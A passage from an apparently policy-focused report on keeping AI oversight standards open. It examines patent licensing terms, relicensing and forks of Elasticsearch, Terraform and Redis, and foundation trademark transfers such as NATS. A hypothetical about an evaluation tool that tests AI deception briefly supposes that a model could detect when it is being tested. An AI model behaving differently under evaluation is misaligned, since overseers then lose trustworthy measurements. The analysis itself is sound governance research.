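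W3C won't normally approve a standard if it knows of an essential patent claim that isn't available for free, so an owner who excludes a patent can't simply start charging for it. Instead, W3C sets up a patent advisory group, which can tell the engineers to design around the patent or recommend ending the work. The group can propose accepting a paid licence only after it has tried to resolve the conflict in other ways, and the public and the members then review the proposal.

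Joining W3C does not by itself oblige a company to license its patents. A company that hopes to charge for its patents can stay out of the working group and still take part in the members' review of the finished text. Its staff must disclose any relevant patents they know of if asked, but the company doesn't have to license them.

### Licences for code and for specifications

The Apache License 2.0, a common open-source licence used by projects such as OpenTelemetry, covers patents as well as copyright. *How to make sense of the Apache 2 patent license* quotes the central clause, in which each contributor gives users a free and permanent patent licence. *Licence Profile* explains that this licence covers patent claims that people would necessarily infringe by using the contribution, alone or in combination with the project it was made for.

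The licence also discourages patent lawsuits. If a user sues anyone for patent infringement over the software, all the patent licences that the user received for it end on the day the suit is filed. End Software Patents' *Patent clauses in software licences* reproduces the clause.

The Apache licence's patent grant covers only the project's code. A developer who reads the specification and writes a new program from scratch gets no patent licence from it. A project that relies on the Apache licence alone may therefore publish an open format that people can safely use only through the project's own software, which gives whoever controls that software a lot of power.

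SPDX's *Community Specification License 1.0*, which the Joint Development Foundation wrote in 2020, requires contributors to license the patent claims needed to implement the specification, whoever writes the code. Contributors can exclude a patent within 45 days of making a contribution, and later only if they couldn't have excluded it then. The licence binds anyone who buys the patents, and users who accept it must license their own necessary claims to each other. Users who sue over an implementation lose the licence, unless they are responding to a lawsuit or enforcing the licence.

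Contributors' promises cover the whole specification only if the group has written a file that defines its scope. Otherwise, each contributor licenses only what it added. The licence also allows a group to approve a text that depends on an excluded patent, so a new group needs its own rule for such cases, similar to W3C's.

### Microsoft's promise for OOXML

A company can also make a promise without joining a group or signing anything. Microsoft's *Open Specification Promise* (2006) irrevocably committed the company not to enforce its necessary patent claims against people who implement the listed specifications. Microsoft later added OOXML to the list and filed the promise with the ISO/IEC committee as its licensing terms.

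The promise covers the required parts of a specification, and the required elements of optional parts, if the specification describes them in detail. People can implement as much or as little of a specification as they like, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Someone who sues over Microsoft's implementation of a specification loses the promise for that specification, but someone who sues another company over its implementation keeps it. The clause therefore mainly protects Microsoft, whereas Apache's protects every user of the software.

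In March 2008, while national bodies were deciding whether to change their votes on OOXML, Software Freedom Law Center's *Microsoft's Open Specification Promise* (2008) advised free-software developers not to rely on the promise. The center, which gives legal help to such projects, made three connected criticisms:

- The promise covered only listed versions, and Microsoft would decide separately about each new one. It could therefore stop protecting developers as soon as the format changed.
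- It covered code only while the code implemented the specification. Someone who copied the same code into a program that did something else would lose protection.
- Developers who used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires that everyone be free to change and share the software, therefore couldn't promise their users that freedom.

Microsoft's *A disappointing surprise from the SFLC* replied that IBM's promise for ODF also covered only listed versions and was stricter than Microsoft's about incomplete implementations. It said Sun's promise covered later versions only if Sun had participated in their development enough to owe a patent licence. The text of Sun's promise in *Microsoft’s Format Covenant Fails Comparison Test with Sun’s* supports this claim about Sun. Microsoft also said it was happy for its own promise to cover developers who used the GPL.

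Microsoft's argument about scope is stronger. W3C's free licences can also be limited to implementing the standard, so the center's objection would apply to W3C's policy too. It would be unreasonable to expect a company to give away a patent for every use because one standard needs it. But the center was right about versions. A promise limited to particular versions is unsafe to build on even if other companies set the same limit, especially if the company that made the promise also has a lot of influence over the next version.

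Microsoft then agreed to extend the promise to future versions of OOXML as long as it took part in each revision until the end, according to ZDNet Australia's *Future versions of OOXML safe*. Stewart Smith, president of Linux Australia, asked what would happen if Microsoft stopped taking part and others continued. The published terms didn't protect those who continued. A list archived in December 2017 named Ecma's first edition and ISO's 2008 and 2012 versions, so anyone using another version had to work out whether Microsoft had stayed to the end of that revision.

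The promise also has no clause binding a company that buys the patents. And it can't protect anyone from other patent owners, as Microsoft states in the text.

None of this was an obstacle to approval at ISO and IEC. Microsoft's *DIS 29500 Meets All JTC 1 IPR Requirements for Approval* pointed out that JTC 1 required only reasonable terms, with or without royalties, and that the company had offered more. This was a fair reading of the rules, so developers who wanted firmer protection had to get it from Microsoft.

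### Four firms and five sets of terms

Imagine that a group publishes the first draft of a logging standard on 1 January and approves it the following year. Four firms each own a patent on something in the first draft:

- Alder contributes its own patented method and stays until the end.
- Birch takes part, but on 1 February it names its patent and refuses to license it under the group's terms.
- Cedar takes part, then leaves on 1 August.
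- Dogwood never joins.

For the unilateral promise, we assume Alder and Cedar copy Microsoft's wording and commit to future versions on the same condition, while Birch leaves the standard off its list. The table shows whether each firm can demand payment from a start-up that implements the approved standard.

| Terms | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/ITU policy | Yes, if it chose paid terms | No, because the patented part has to come out | Yes, unless it had already chosen the free option | Yes |
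| W3C policy | No | Only if W3C makes an exception or approves without knowing the claim is essential | No, because it left after the 90 days | Yes |
| Apache License 2.0 | No, if the start-up uses the project's code | Yes, unless code it contributed uses the patent | Yes, unless code it contributed uses the patent | Yes |
| Community Specification License | No | Yes, if the group approves the text anyway | Not for drafts it had licensed, but arguable for the approved version | Yes |
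| Unilateral promise | No | Yes | Yes, because it didn't finish the revision | Yes |

Under the Community Specification License, a firm that withdraws keeps its existing obligations and takes on no new ones. Cedar's position is open to dispute because the licence treats drafts and the approved version separately and doesn't specify which obligation applies if the same clause appears in both. A group that uses the licence should add a sentence to settle this.

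Dogwood can demand payment under all five, because a contract or promise binds only those who make it. Under the ISO policy, someone could report Dogwood's patent and the organisations would ask for a declaration, but Dogwood could ignore the request. The group has some leverage if Dogwood sells AI systems that use the standard, because Dogwood would then need Alder's patent. Under several of these terms, Alder could require a free licence in return. The group has no such leverage over a firm that owns patents but makes no products.

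### Whether free terms hold

Streaming services use codecs, methods of compressing and restoring video, to send films over the internet. ISO, IEC and ITU jointly developed one codec, HEVC (also called H.265), under a policy that allows patent owners to charge royalties. The Alliance for Open Media, an industry group that includes Google, Netflix and Meta, released AV1 in 2018 as a royalty-free alternative.

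Licensing HEVC patents has become a large business. Access Advance runs patent pools, which sell one licence to many owners' patents. It reported that 28 companies took a licence to its HEVC pool in the first half of 2026 (Access Advance, 2026). Some owners prefer to negotiate alone. InterDigital, which has more than 10,000 video and codec patents, including some essential to HEVC, sued Disney in February 2025. Van der Sar (2025) reported in *Hollywood Warns* that the film studios' association backed Disney and called such patent demands "extortionary".

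In that dispute, InterDigital was seeking €101.7 million from Disney by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *InterDigital Seeks $118 Million from Disney in Patent Fight* (2026). Ozer (2026), in *Codec Wars Get Real*, describes reports that Disney had withdrawn its sharpest, high-contrast video format in 11 European countries. Disputes like this can involve streaming patents that no codec standard requires, so they are only rough evidence of what HEVC costs. But they show how much pressure a patent owner can put on a very large company.

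These claims extend to AV1 too. Access Advance also sells a licence for video distribution that covers AV1, HEVC and two other codecs. In July 2026, Telecompaper's *Meta takes up licence for Access Advance VDP patent pool* reported that Meta had taken this licence, shortly after the Chinese company Alibaba did. In August, soon after the release of AV1's successor, AV2, Access Advance (2026) invited patent owners to discuss another pool, for devices and software that use either codec.

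Meta belongs to the group behind AV1, a royalty-free codec, but now has a licence from Access Advance's pool, which claims patents on AV1. This is decent evidence that royalty-free terms don't remove the risk of patent claims from outsiders. The pool's claim doesn't prove that AV1 infringes anything, and Access Advance makes its money from such licences. Meta's licence covers four codecs, so it may have wanted protection mainly for HEVC, or decided that paying was cheaper than going to court.

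Royalty-free terms are still useful. AV1's developers, who include some of the companies most likely to own patents essential to it, agreed not to charge for theirs. Stopping participants from charging matters a great deal for an oversight standard, because they are often the vendors being overseen.

### Patent terms for AI standards

The common policy lets patent owners charge companies for following ISO/IEC's logging standard or JTC 21's European standards. The EU court ruling on access to harmonised standards gives people a right to read certain texts, but not a right to use the patented methods in them. A company could therefore read a standard for free and still have to pay a competitor to follow it and get the presumption of conformity.

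It is hard to tell from official records which patents cover AI monitoring, evaluation or provenance (methods of showing where content came from). The ISO, IEC and ITU databases list only what people have declared, and the organisations don't certify that the databases are accurate or complete. An AI standard with no declarations may still depend on someone's patent. Patent offices also usually keep applications secret for about 18 months, so a search in December 2026 would miss most applications filed since mid-2025. AI companies have been building many new monitoring tools during that period.

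A new body should start with W3C's patent policy and strengthen it. The free licence should bind later owners of the patents and cover the methods used in the reference implementation and the conformance test, even where another method would meet the specification. A company that votes on the standard should have to give the licence whether or not it joined the working group. The body should also pay for a patent search before it approves a text, and prefer techniques published more than 20 years ago where these work well enough.

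ISO and CEN committees can't impose all of these terms on companies, but a national body can decide how it votes. It could announce early that it will oppose any oversight standard with a known essential patent unless the owner agrees to license the patent for free and not to restrict testing. If enough countries did this, a vendor that wanted its method in the standard would have to give up licensing fees.

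## Securing copyright and the right to fork

A patent licence lets people use the methods in a standard, but they also need the copyright owner's permission to copy or change its text and code. Open-source licences give everyone that permission, for any purpose. The permission lasts for versions already published, but a company that controls a project can often relicense later ones. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects that vendors have relicensed since 2018.

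Users who reject the new terms can fork the last open version. Forking has worked well for some databases and infrastructure tools, but it would protect users of an AI evaluation tool much less.

### Who can close a project

Employers usually own the copyright in code their employees write. If a company's staff wrote a whole project, the company can change the licence of later versions whenever it likes. Most popular projects also contain code from outsiders, and the company needs rights to that code too. It can get them in two ways.

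A contributor licence agreement (CLA) is a contract that people accept before a company takes their code. Edge (2023), in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*, quotes the agreement used by HashiCorp, an infrastructure software company. Contributors give HashiCorp a permanent and irrevocable licence to copy, change, distribute and sublicense their work. They keep their copyright, but the right to sublicense lets HashiCorp pass the work on under terms it alone chooses.

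The other is a permissive licence, such as BSD or Apache 2.0, which lets anyone put the code into a closed product as long as they keep the copyright notices and meet a few other conditions. The company can therefore use outsiders' code on the same terms as everybody else, and release its new code under a restrictive licence.

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, is stricter because anyone who distributes a changed version must keep it under the same licence. If contributors also keep their copyright and sign no CLA, a company that wants to close the project must get every contributor's consent or replace the code of those who refuse. The Linux kernel works this way and has tens of thousands of copyright owners, so Edge considers a licence change effectively impossible.

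| Arrangement | Can the company close later versions? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company owns all the code | Yes | A tool written entirely by its staff |
| Outsiders sign a broad CLA | Yes, whatever the public licence | Terraform |
| Outsiders keep their rights under a permissive licence | Yes, and so can anyone else | Redis |
| Outsiders keep their rights under a copyleft licence | Only if they all agree or it replaces their code | Linux |

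A project needs both a copyleft licence and copyright spread among many holders to stop its owner from restricting later versions. Redis, a database, had many outside authors but a permissive licence, so its owner could close later versions without asking them. MongoDB, another database, used the AGPL, a copyleft licence, but the company held broad rights to the code and so could switch to a more restrictive licence in 2018.

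### Elastic and the promise on its website

Elasticsearch is a search engine for large collections of text, such as companies' system logs. Its owner, Elastic, announced in January 2021 that it would stop using the Apache licence. From February, users could choose between Elastic's own licence and MongoDB's Server Side Public License (SSPL). Anyone who sells SSPL software as an online service must publish the source code of the whole service, including its monitoring and backup systems. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source most of the industry follows, has approved neither licence.

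Elastic complained in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that cloud providers sold its software as a service "without contributing back", and that others had misused its trademarks. It mainly meant Amazon. But in 2018 Elastic had said it would never change the licence of its Apache-licensed code, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, quoted this in response.

Critics disagreed about what had made the change possible. DeVault (2021), an open-source developer, blamed the CLA in *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic* and told developers never to sign one, arguing that the software belonged to its 1,573 contributors, who had kept their copyright. IanKelling (2021) answered a similar argument in *Elastic promises "open"—delivers proprietary* by pointing out that the Apache licence is permissive, so Elastic could have closed later versions without a CLA. IanKelling seems to be right, so refusing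 to sign would have achieved little at Elastic, though it would have mattered at a copyleft project.

In *Two types of open source communities*, Riehle thought that nobody had a right to feel fooled by Elastic, because it had always been a commercial company. Riehle hadn't seen Elastic make any promises, but when a reader posted one from 2018, Riehle admitted that it made Elastic look worse.

Amazon forked the last Apache-licensed version of Elasticsearch on 12 April 2021 and called it OpenSearch. In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. Elastic said in its announcement that the 2021 licence change had been painful but had worked, because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and customers were less confused about which product belonged to which company. Elastic had expected a fork and seems to have benefited from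 it, so the threat of a fork doesn't always deter an owner from changing its licence.

The return to open source was also partial. The new license option covered only the free part of the source code, according to APMdigest's *Elastic Announces Open Source License for Elasticsearch and Kibana Source Code*. FOSS Force reported that X-Pack, which adds security, alerting and monitoring, appeared to remain proprietary.

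### HashiCorp and the non-binding introduction

HashiCorp's Terraform lets companies set up servers and other infrastructure from configuration files. On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp moved future releases from the Mozilla Public License (MPL) to the Business Source License. People could still use the code commercially unless they competed with HashiCorp, and each version would return to the MPL after four years.

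HashiCorp gave much the same reason as Elastic, that other vendors were building businesses on its work without contributing materially in return. Vendors that competed with HashiCorp would no longer get new releases, bug fixes or security patches.

The CLA mattered more at HashiCorp than at Elastic, because the MPL is a limited form of copyleft that covers changes to existing files. The introduction to HashiCorp's agreement had told contributors that its purpose was to keep the projects under free and open-source licences. HashiCorp changed this to "source code-available licenses", but didn't have to change the legal terms, because they had never contained that limit. Contributors who rely on a promise in a CLA's introduction should check that the binding terms include it too.

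Within two weeks, nearly 100 companies had signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the decision. They worried that the ban on competing was vague, and that HashiCorp could turn a customer into a competitor by launching a new product. Edge doubted that a new promise from HashiCorp would have settled these concerns, since a later owner could drop it. HashiCorp's shareholders approved a sale to IBM the following July.

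HashiCorp didn't give way, and the group forked Terraform on 25 August. The fork, OpenTofu, joined the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

### Redis and its outside developers

Redis is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. The company behind it, also called Redis, put some add-ons under a restrictive licence in 2018 but promised that the database itself would always stay under the BSD licence. It repeated the promise in 2021. By then it had given major decisions to a core team of three Redis employees, one person from Alibaba and one from AWS. The company would therefore have had a majority even if the team had voted on the licence.

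On 20 March 2024 Redis announced that later versions would use the Server Side Public License (SSPL) or a licence of its own. Redis (2024) argued that it sponsored most of the development while the largest cloud providers made most of the sales. It began requiring contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement only at that point, so it had not needed one to relicense.

The complaint about money may well be fair, but in 2019 Redis's previous chief executive had gone further and accused cloud companies of contributing nothing. In *The race to replace Redis*, Brockmeier (2024) checked the 967 commits (recorded changes to the code) since version 7.0.0. One engineer at Tencent, a Chinese technology company with a cloud business, had made nearly a quarter of them.

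Several of the outsiders started a fork, Valkey, within days. The Linux Foundation (2024) announced it on 28 March with support from AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (2025) reports that Redis added the AGPL as an option from version 8 in May 2025, after its original creator had pushed for an open licence. Valkey kept the BSD licence.

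Neither Elastic nor Redis has given up the power to relicense. Outsiders who use the AGPL versions must follow that license's copyleft terms, but each company's contributor license agreement lets it release later versions under other terms.

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before | Apache 2.0 | MPL 2.0 | BSD |
| Company's route | CLA, though the licence was enough | CLA | Permissive licence |
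| Date of change | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Fork | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |
| Days until the fork | 68 | 15 | 8 |
| Partial return | AGPL option, August 2024 | Each version opens after four years | AGPL option, May 2025 |

### Who wrote the code before and after

Dawn Foster studied all three cases for CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities. Foster downloaded the commits to each project's main code repository and identified contributors' employers from their profiles and email addresses. If an employer was still unclear, Foster searched LinkedIn and asked people involved, provided the contributor had made at least 10 commits for Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five for one of the smaller projects.

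In the table, the main company is the project's owner or, for OpenTofu and Valkey, the organisation with the most contributors. The percentages are shares of all lines added.

| Project and period | Main company's people | Other people | Main company's share of lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before | 67 | 3 | 96% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 | 2 | 96% |
| OpenSearch, first year | 7 (Amazon) | 2 | 80% |
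| OpenSearch, last year under Amazon | 40 (Amazon) | 6 | 63% |
| Terraform, year before | 21 | 2 | 93% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 | 2 | 90% |
| OpenTofu, first year | 10 (Spacelift) | 21 | 55% |
| Redis, year before | 6 | 12 | 80% |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 0 | 75% |
| Valkey, first six months | 13 (Amazon) | 16 | 18% |

Elastic and HashiCorp wrote almost all of their code themselves both before and after relicensing, which supports their complaint that others contributed little. At Redis, outsiders made 54% of the commits in the year before relicensing and employees made 28%. The employees added more lines, but mostly because of a few very large changes. After the relicensing, all 12 active outsiders stopped or made only a few last commits. Most moved to Valkey, where 18 of the 29 people in Foster's count had worked on Redis.

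Amazon's share of the work on OpenSearch also depends on the measure, but by either measure OpenSearch had replaced one dominant company with another. In the first year, Amazon's active employees added 80% of the lines and deleted 91%, but they made only 34% of the commits. About half of the commits came from people with fewer than ten each, whose employers Foster didn't look up by hand. Some of them probably worked for Amazon too, so 34% is likely an underestimate.

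Comparing the number of contributors to Redis and Valkey is risky because the two counts seem to follow different rules. Foster says the 29 Valkey contributors made at least five commits each, but the figures include two Samsung employees who made five between them. The Valkey count therefore seems to include everyone from any organisation whose employees made at least five commits in total, which is a looser rule than the one for Redis. This doesn't affect the finding that outside contributors left Redis.

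Foster (2025), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, extended the Valkey count to a full year and found 52 people at 13 companies. Of these, 22 had worked on Redis and the other 30 were newcomers, up from 11 in the earlier count. Using GitHub bookmarks and copies as a rough sign of use, Foster also found that the original projects had lost some users to the forks, especially to OpenTofu and Valkey.

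The study is good evidence about who wrote the code but much weaker evidence about why forks succeed, because Foster chose only projects whose forks had survived. MongoDB and Sentry, an error-tracking tool, changed their licences without producing a popular fork. Foster concludes that forks under a neutral foundation attract a wider range of organisations than forks under one company. But only one of the three forks, OpenSearch, started under one company, and the two foundation forks had several companies behind them from the start. Three cases can't separate the effect of the foundation from the effect of those companies. CHAOSS's *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?* (2025) also says it was too early to judge the projects' ultimate success.

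### Why some forks last

Valkey had almost every advantage a fork can have. Experienced outsiders already knew the code, large companies paid them to continue, the project started within eight days, and no single company owned it. Comparing Valkey with another Redis fork helps show how much each advantage mattered.

DeVault, the critic of CLAs, started Redict in the same month as Valkey and from the same version of Redis. Redict used a copyleft licence and required no CLA, so it had better legal protection than Valkey against another relicensing. Despite its quick start and good licence, it shut down in November 2026 because it had failed to build a lasting community, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026). Krčmář's *Redict končí, jeho autor doporučuje přejít na Valkey* reports that DeVault advised users to move to Valkey.

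Outside contributors helped Valkey a lot, but a fork can survive with few or none. Nine people who worked on OpenSearch had contributed to Elasticsearch in its last year as open source, and five of them were already at Amazon. None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform, so they had to learn the code as they went.

All three surviving forks shared the advantage of funding from rivals. Amazon wanted to keep selling a search service. Spacelift, which wrote over half of OpenTofu's new code, sells an infrastructure management service that works with Terraform. The cloud companies behind Valkey would otherwise have had to negotiate with Redis over every new version. Without such support, a fork can easily fall behind. KeyDB, a Redis fork from 2019, lacked many newer features by 2024 because one of its founders had little time for work that didn't affect Snap, which had bought KeyDB.

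A neutral home probably matters most for attracting a second and third company. RedMonk's *The Post-Valkey World* argues that OpenSearch made little impact on Elasticsearch's popularity partly because none of Amazon's big cloud rivals had committed to it. Customers had to choose between Elastic, which concentrated on search, and Amazon, which had hundreds of other projects. Amazon gave OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

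Valkey was doing well in late 2026. Pham (2026), in *ValkeyConf 2026*, reports more maintainers and the project's busiest quarter yet, partly because AI tools helped people write new code faster. This is the project's own account, but there is outside evidence too. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reports that Cloud.gov, which hosts software for US agencies, is replacing Redis with Valkey and has told existing users to move by 15 January 2027. The Linux Foundation's *Valkey 9.2 Lowers Cost of AI Workloads On Existing Infrastructure* announces a new version. OpenSearch and OpenTofu are harder to judge because Foster's figures for both end in September 2024.

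### Who would pay to fork an oversight standard

The database forks had rich sponsors because the new licences threatened those sponsors' profits, but an oversight standard can lose its value without threatening any vendor's profits.

The right to fork does more to keep a standard neutral between vendors than to keep it independent of them. If an AI company owns a popular safety test and forbids its competitors to use it, they have a good reason to pay for a fork, because they need the test to reassure their customers. But if the owner makes the test easier and every AI company is pleased, the companies that could most easily afford to maintain the stricter version would rather see it disappear. Outsiders would still have the legal right to fork it, but governments, insurers or charities would have to pay.

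Vendors can also use the right to fork. If an independent group publishes a demanding test under an open licence, several companies could fork it, remove the hardest parts and promote the result as an industry standard. A licence can't prevent this without also preventing good forks, so regulators and customers have to decide which version to accept.

Many formal standards don't allow forks. ISO and IEC's copyright terms forbid copying their texts without permission, so a group that dislikes a new edition would have to write its own standard from scratch. Even with permission, a fork of a harmonised European standard wouldn't carry the presumption of conformity, which applies only to the text named in the Official Journal.

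Owners can also close a project without changing its licence. Foster gives the example of Puppet, a tool for configuring servers. Its owner, Perforce, made development and releases private, and users responded with a fork called OpenVox. The owner of an AI test could similarly leave the old code online and keep all new test questions private.

### An evaluation tool changes hands

AI companies sometimes publish their own evaluation tools as open source, as Anthropic did with Petri. In a different, hypothetical case, a small firm called Larch owns a tool with 2,000 items that test whether AI agents deceive their users. Larch has published 1,500 of the items under an open licence, together with the code that runs the tests, and keeps the other 500 secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Four AI developers let Larch test models before release, and a regulator's guidance recommends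 version 3 of the tool.

An AI vendor then buys Larch and releases version 4 under a licence that bans rival evaluators from using it. Several universities fork version 3.

| Part of the tool | What the universities keep | What they must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Version 3 and the right to change it | Later fixes and support for new models |
| Published items | All 1,500 | Replacements for items that models have since learned |
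| Secret items | Nothing | 500 new items and a secure way to store them |
| Past results | Published scores | A way to compare them with new scores |
| Access to models | Whatever the developers sell to the public | Agreements to test unreleased models |
| Name | The right to say what the fork is based on, within trademark law | A new name and a reputation |
| Legal recognition | The reference to version 3, until the regulator changes it | Recognition for every later version of the fork |

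The code is probably the easiest part to maintain, especially now that AI tools can write much of it. The universities would still have to find flaws in the tests. For example, if Larch learned that a model could detect when it was being tested, Larch could fix the test in version 4 without telling the universities.

Without the secret items, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. Suppose a model passed 80% of the 1,500 published items and 40% of the 500 secret ones in version 3, for an overall score of 70%. If the universities use only the published items, the same model will score 80% and look more honest than it did before.

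The universities could write 500 new secret items. But if the old model passed 40% of the old items and a new model passes 52% of the new ones, nobody can tell whether the new model is better or the new items are easier. To find out, the universities would have to run the old model on the new items. If it passes 50% of them, the new items are probably about ten percentage points easier, and the new model is only slightly better than the old one.

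This method has two weaknesses. Chance alone can move a score on 500 items by about four points in either direction, so a difference of two points between models means little. The method also works only while the developer still offers the old model, so a fork that starts a year late may be unable to connect its scores with the earlier ones. Larch could have prevented much of this by giving a copy of the secret items to another organisation, with instructions to share them with a fork if Larch ever restricted the tool.

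Access to unreleased models could be even harder to replace. The four developers had agreements with Larch, and Larch's open licence doesn't oblige them to sign new ones with the universities. They could keep working with the new owner and truthfully say that an evaluator had tested their models. The universities could still test models already on sale, but they might find a dangerous flaw only after the public had started using them.

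### Terms to set before outsiders contribute

A new project should let contributors keep their copyright and ask them only to confirm that they have the right to submit their work. Open-source projects often do this with a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. Dolan (2023) says in *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* that this is the more common arrangement at the Linux Foundation.

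Copyleft protects the software that runs the tests better than a permissive licence does. Under the AGPL, an evaluator that changed the software and offered it as an online service would have to share its changes with users, which would help others check the results. This requirement wouldn't cover a developer that ran a changed version privately on its own models. Some companies avoid the AGPL, so a project that mainly needs wide adoption may reasonably prefer the Apache licence and accept that others can make closed versions.

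Scattered copyright may also leave a project unable to fix a serious flaw in its licence, as Edge notes about Linux. A CLA can solve this if contributors sign it with a nonprofit and its binding terms allow only open-source licences. HashiCorp's agreement lacked both safeguards. Dolan claims that no project in a community-focused foundation has moved to a restrictive licence of this kind. Dolan works for the Linux Foundation and so has a stake in the argument, but the legal limits on nonprofits make the claim plausible.

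The standard's text and its published test items need their own licence, since a software licence may not cover them. This licence should allow modified copies under a different name, and the contributors' patent promises should cover those copies too. Regulators can help by recommending a numbered version that people may freely copy, and by reviewing any new version before they recommend it. If the owner then closes the project, companies can keep using the recommended version while a fork applies for recognition.

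## Transferring a project to a foundation

Valkey and OpenTofu had to start under new names because the companies behind Redis and Terraform kept the old ones. A foundation transfer is meant to prevent this by giving a project's name, accounts and legal home to a nonprofit. How much control a company gives up depends on what it hands over, though companies often announce such a transfer as proof that they have given up control.

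### What a complete transfer moves

A company can give away some parts of a project and keep others. The table lists the six that matter most.

| Part of the project | What its holder can do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark (name and logo) | Stop others from using the name in a confusing way, and so decide which version is official | The company has promised the trademark but hasn't signed it over |
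| Domain name | Decide what people read and download at the project's address | The account belongs to a company employee |
| Code repositories | Give or remove access, and change or delete the code | Every administrator works for the company |
| Release keys | Mark a new version as genuine so that users' computers accept it | The keys sit on the company's servers |
| Power to appoint maintainers | Choose who accepts or rejects changes | The company's staff appoint their own successors |
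| Power to amend the rules | Reassign any of the other powers | Only the founders can propose a change |

People tend to overlook release keys, which are used to sign new versions of software. Suppose a foundation owns a logging tool's name and repositories, but an AI vendor still holds the release key. The foundation's maintainers could fix a flaw, but users' computers would reject the repaired version because it lacked the right signature. The vendor could also sign a version that records less, and many computers would install it automatically.

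The Linux Foundation uses standard documents to transfer a project's property. The *Technical Project Getting Started Checklist* from LF Edge, a branch of the foundation, calls for the project's trademark, domain, social media accounts and GitHub repositories. The checklist requires the name even if it isn't a registered trademark. The foundation's *Form of Trademark Assignment* (2022) gives the executive director a power of attorney, so the foundation can complete any remaining paperwork itself. For code, the foundation needs access to each GitHub organisation (the shared account that holds a project's repositories), but it leaves daily administration to the project.

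Each project's own governance rules determine who can appoint maintainers and amend those rules. A company can therefore complete all the paperwork for transferring a project to a foundation and still decide what goes into the next version.

### The trademark that Synadia kept

NATS is open-source software that lets the parts of a large application send each other messages. Derek Collison created it, and his company, Synadia, gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in 2018. CNCF is part of the Linux Foundation and hosts more than 200 projects, including Kubernetes. CNCF's charter requires every project to transfer its trademark and logo to the Linux Foundation.

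CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the Integrity of Open Source* (2025) gives the foundation's side of what happened next. Synadia promised in writing to hand over its trademarks, but a dispute with Major League Baseball, whose Washington team is nicknamed the Nats, delayed the transfer. CNCF paid for lawyers to help and rejected settlement terms that might have limited how the community used the name. It told Synadia it could either rename the open-source project and keep NATS as its own brand, or settle with the league and then transfer the trademarks. Synadia chose to settle and transfer. CNCF later paid it $10,000 towards its registration costs, but Synadia never signed the trademarks over.

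The problem then went unresolved for about five years. In Runtime's *Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute*, Collison said Synadia had believed the transfer was due only when NATS "graduated", CNCF's term for reaching its top level of maturity. Chris Aniszczyk, CNCF's chief technology officer, said the foundation had assumed that members would eventually follow rules they had signed.

In March 2025 Synadia's lawyers demanded the domain and the repositories within two weeks. The Stack's *We want it back* quotes their argument that the trademark promise was "not an actual assignment of any rights" and too vague to enforce. Maintainers who worked for Synadia had also apparently voted in private to leave CNCF. Their proposal would have given Synadia exclusive control of the project and put the NATS server under the Business Source License, the type of licence HashiCorp had chosen for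 Terraform.

In *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io*, Collison (2025) answered that Synadia had never considered relicensing everything. He said a version of the server would always stay under the Apache licence, and the restricted versions would return to that licence after a few years. He also wrote that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97% of the contributions to the server, and that the most active outside contributor ranked 22nd. CNCF counted more than 700 other organisations that had contributed to the project. Both figures may be right, since hundreds of organisations could each have contributed a small fix.

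Collison's complaint about paying for almost everything seems fair. It was a reason to fork the code under a new name, as Grafana had done with another CNCF project, but Synadia wanted to keep the name it had promised to give away.

CNCF made the dispute public on 24 April. It called for new maintainers and asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations. A week later the two sides settled. According to CNCF (2025), Synadia agreed to assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation, CNCF kept the domain and the repositories, and any restricted version from Synadia would need a different name.

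CNCF already held the project's domain and repositories, which probably made a large difference. Synadia had the trademark registrations and most of the active developers, but it couldn't change what people downloaded from the project's own address. If it had controlled the domain and repositories too, it could have released the restricted server as NATS and left CNCF to find a new name for the open one. Bad publicity also helped. Collison told Runtime that the damage to the ecosystem wasn't worth it.

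No contract could have transferred Synadia's engineers, though. The Stack noted that it was very unclear who would have maintained NATS if Synadia had walked away. An AI vendor that writes nearly all of an evaluation tool's code could cause the same problem, even after a legally perfect transfer, by giving its staff other work.

The paperwork is easier to fix. Under CNCF's onboarding list, new projects sign a contribution agreement and transfer any trademarks before CNCF staff do the rest of the work. That order is right because Synadia received seven years of support, including two security audits that cost over $90,000, while it still owned the project's name. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, said that contributing a trademark is one of the few truly irreversible steps, and that some vendors don't realize this when they do it. A foundation should explain that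 the transfer is irreversible before anyone signs.

### The trademark that Google gave away first

Google gave up the Istio trademark early but took longer to transfer everything else. Istio manages the traffic between the parts of an application that runs on many machines. Google, IBM and the ride-hailing company Lyft launched it in 2017, and Google owned the trademark.

In July 2020, Google announced in *Open and neutral* (Suchter, 2020) that the trademark would go to the Open Usage Commons, an organisation Google had just launched that deals only with trademarks. Suchter acknowledged that it would have no role in deciding who gets to vote on a project.

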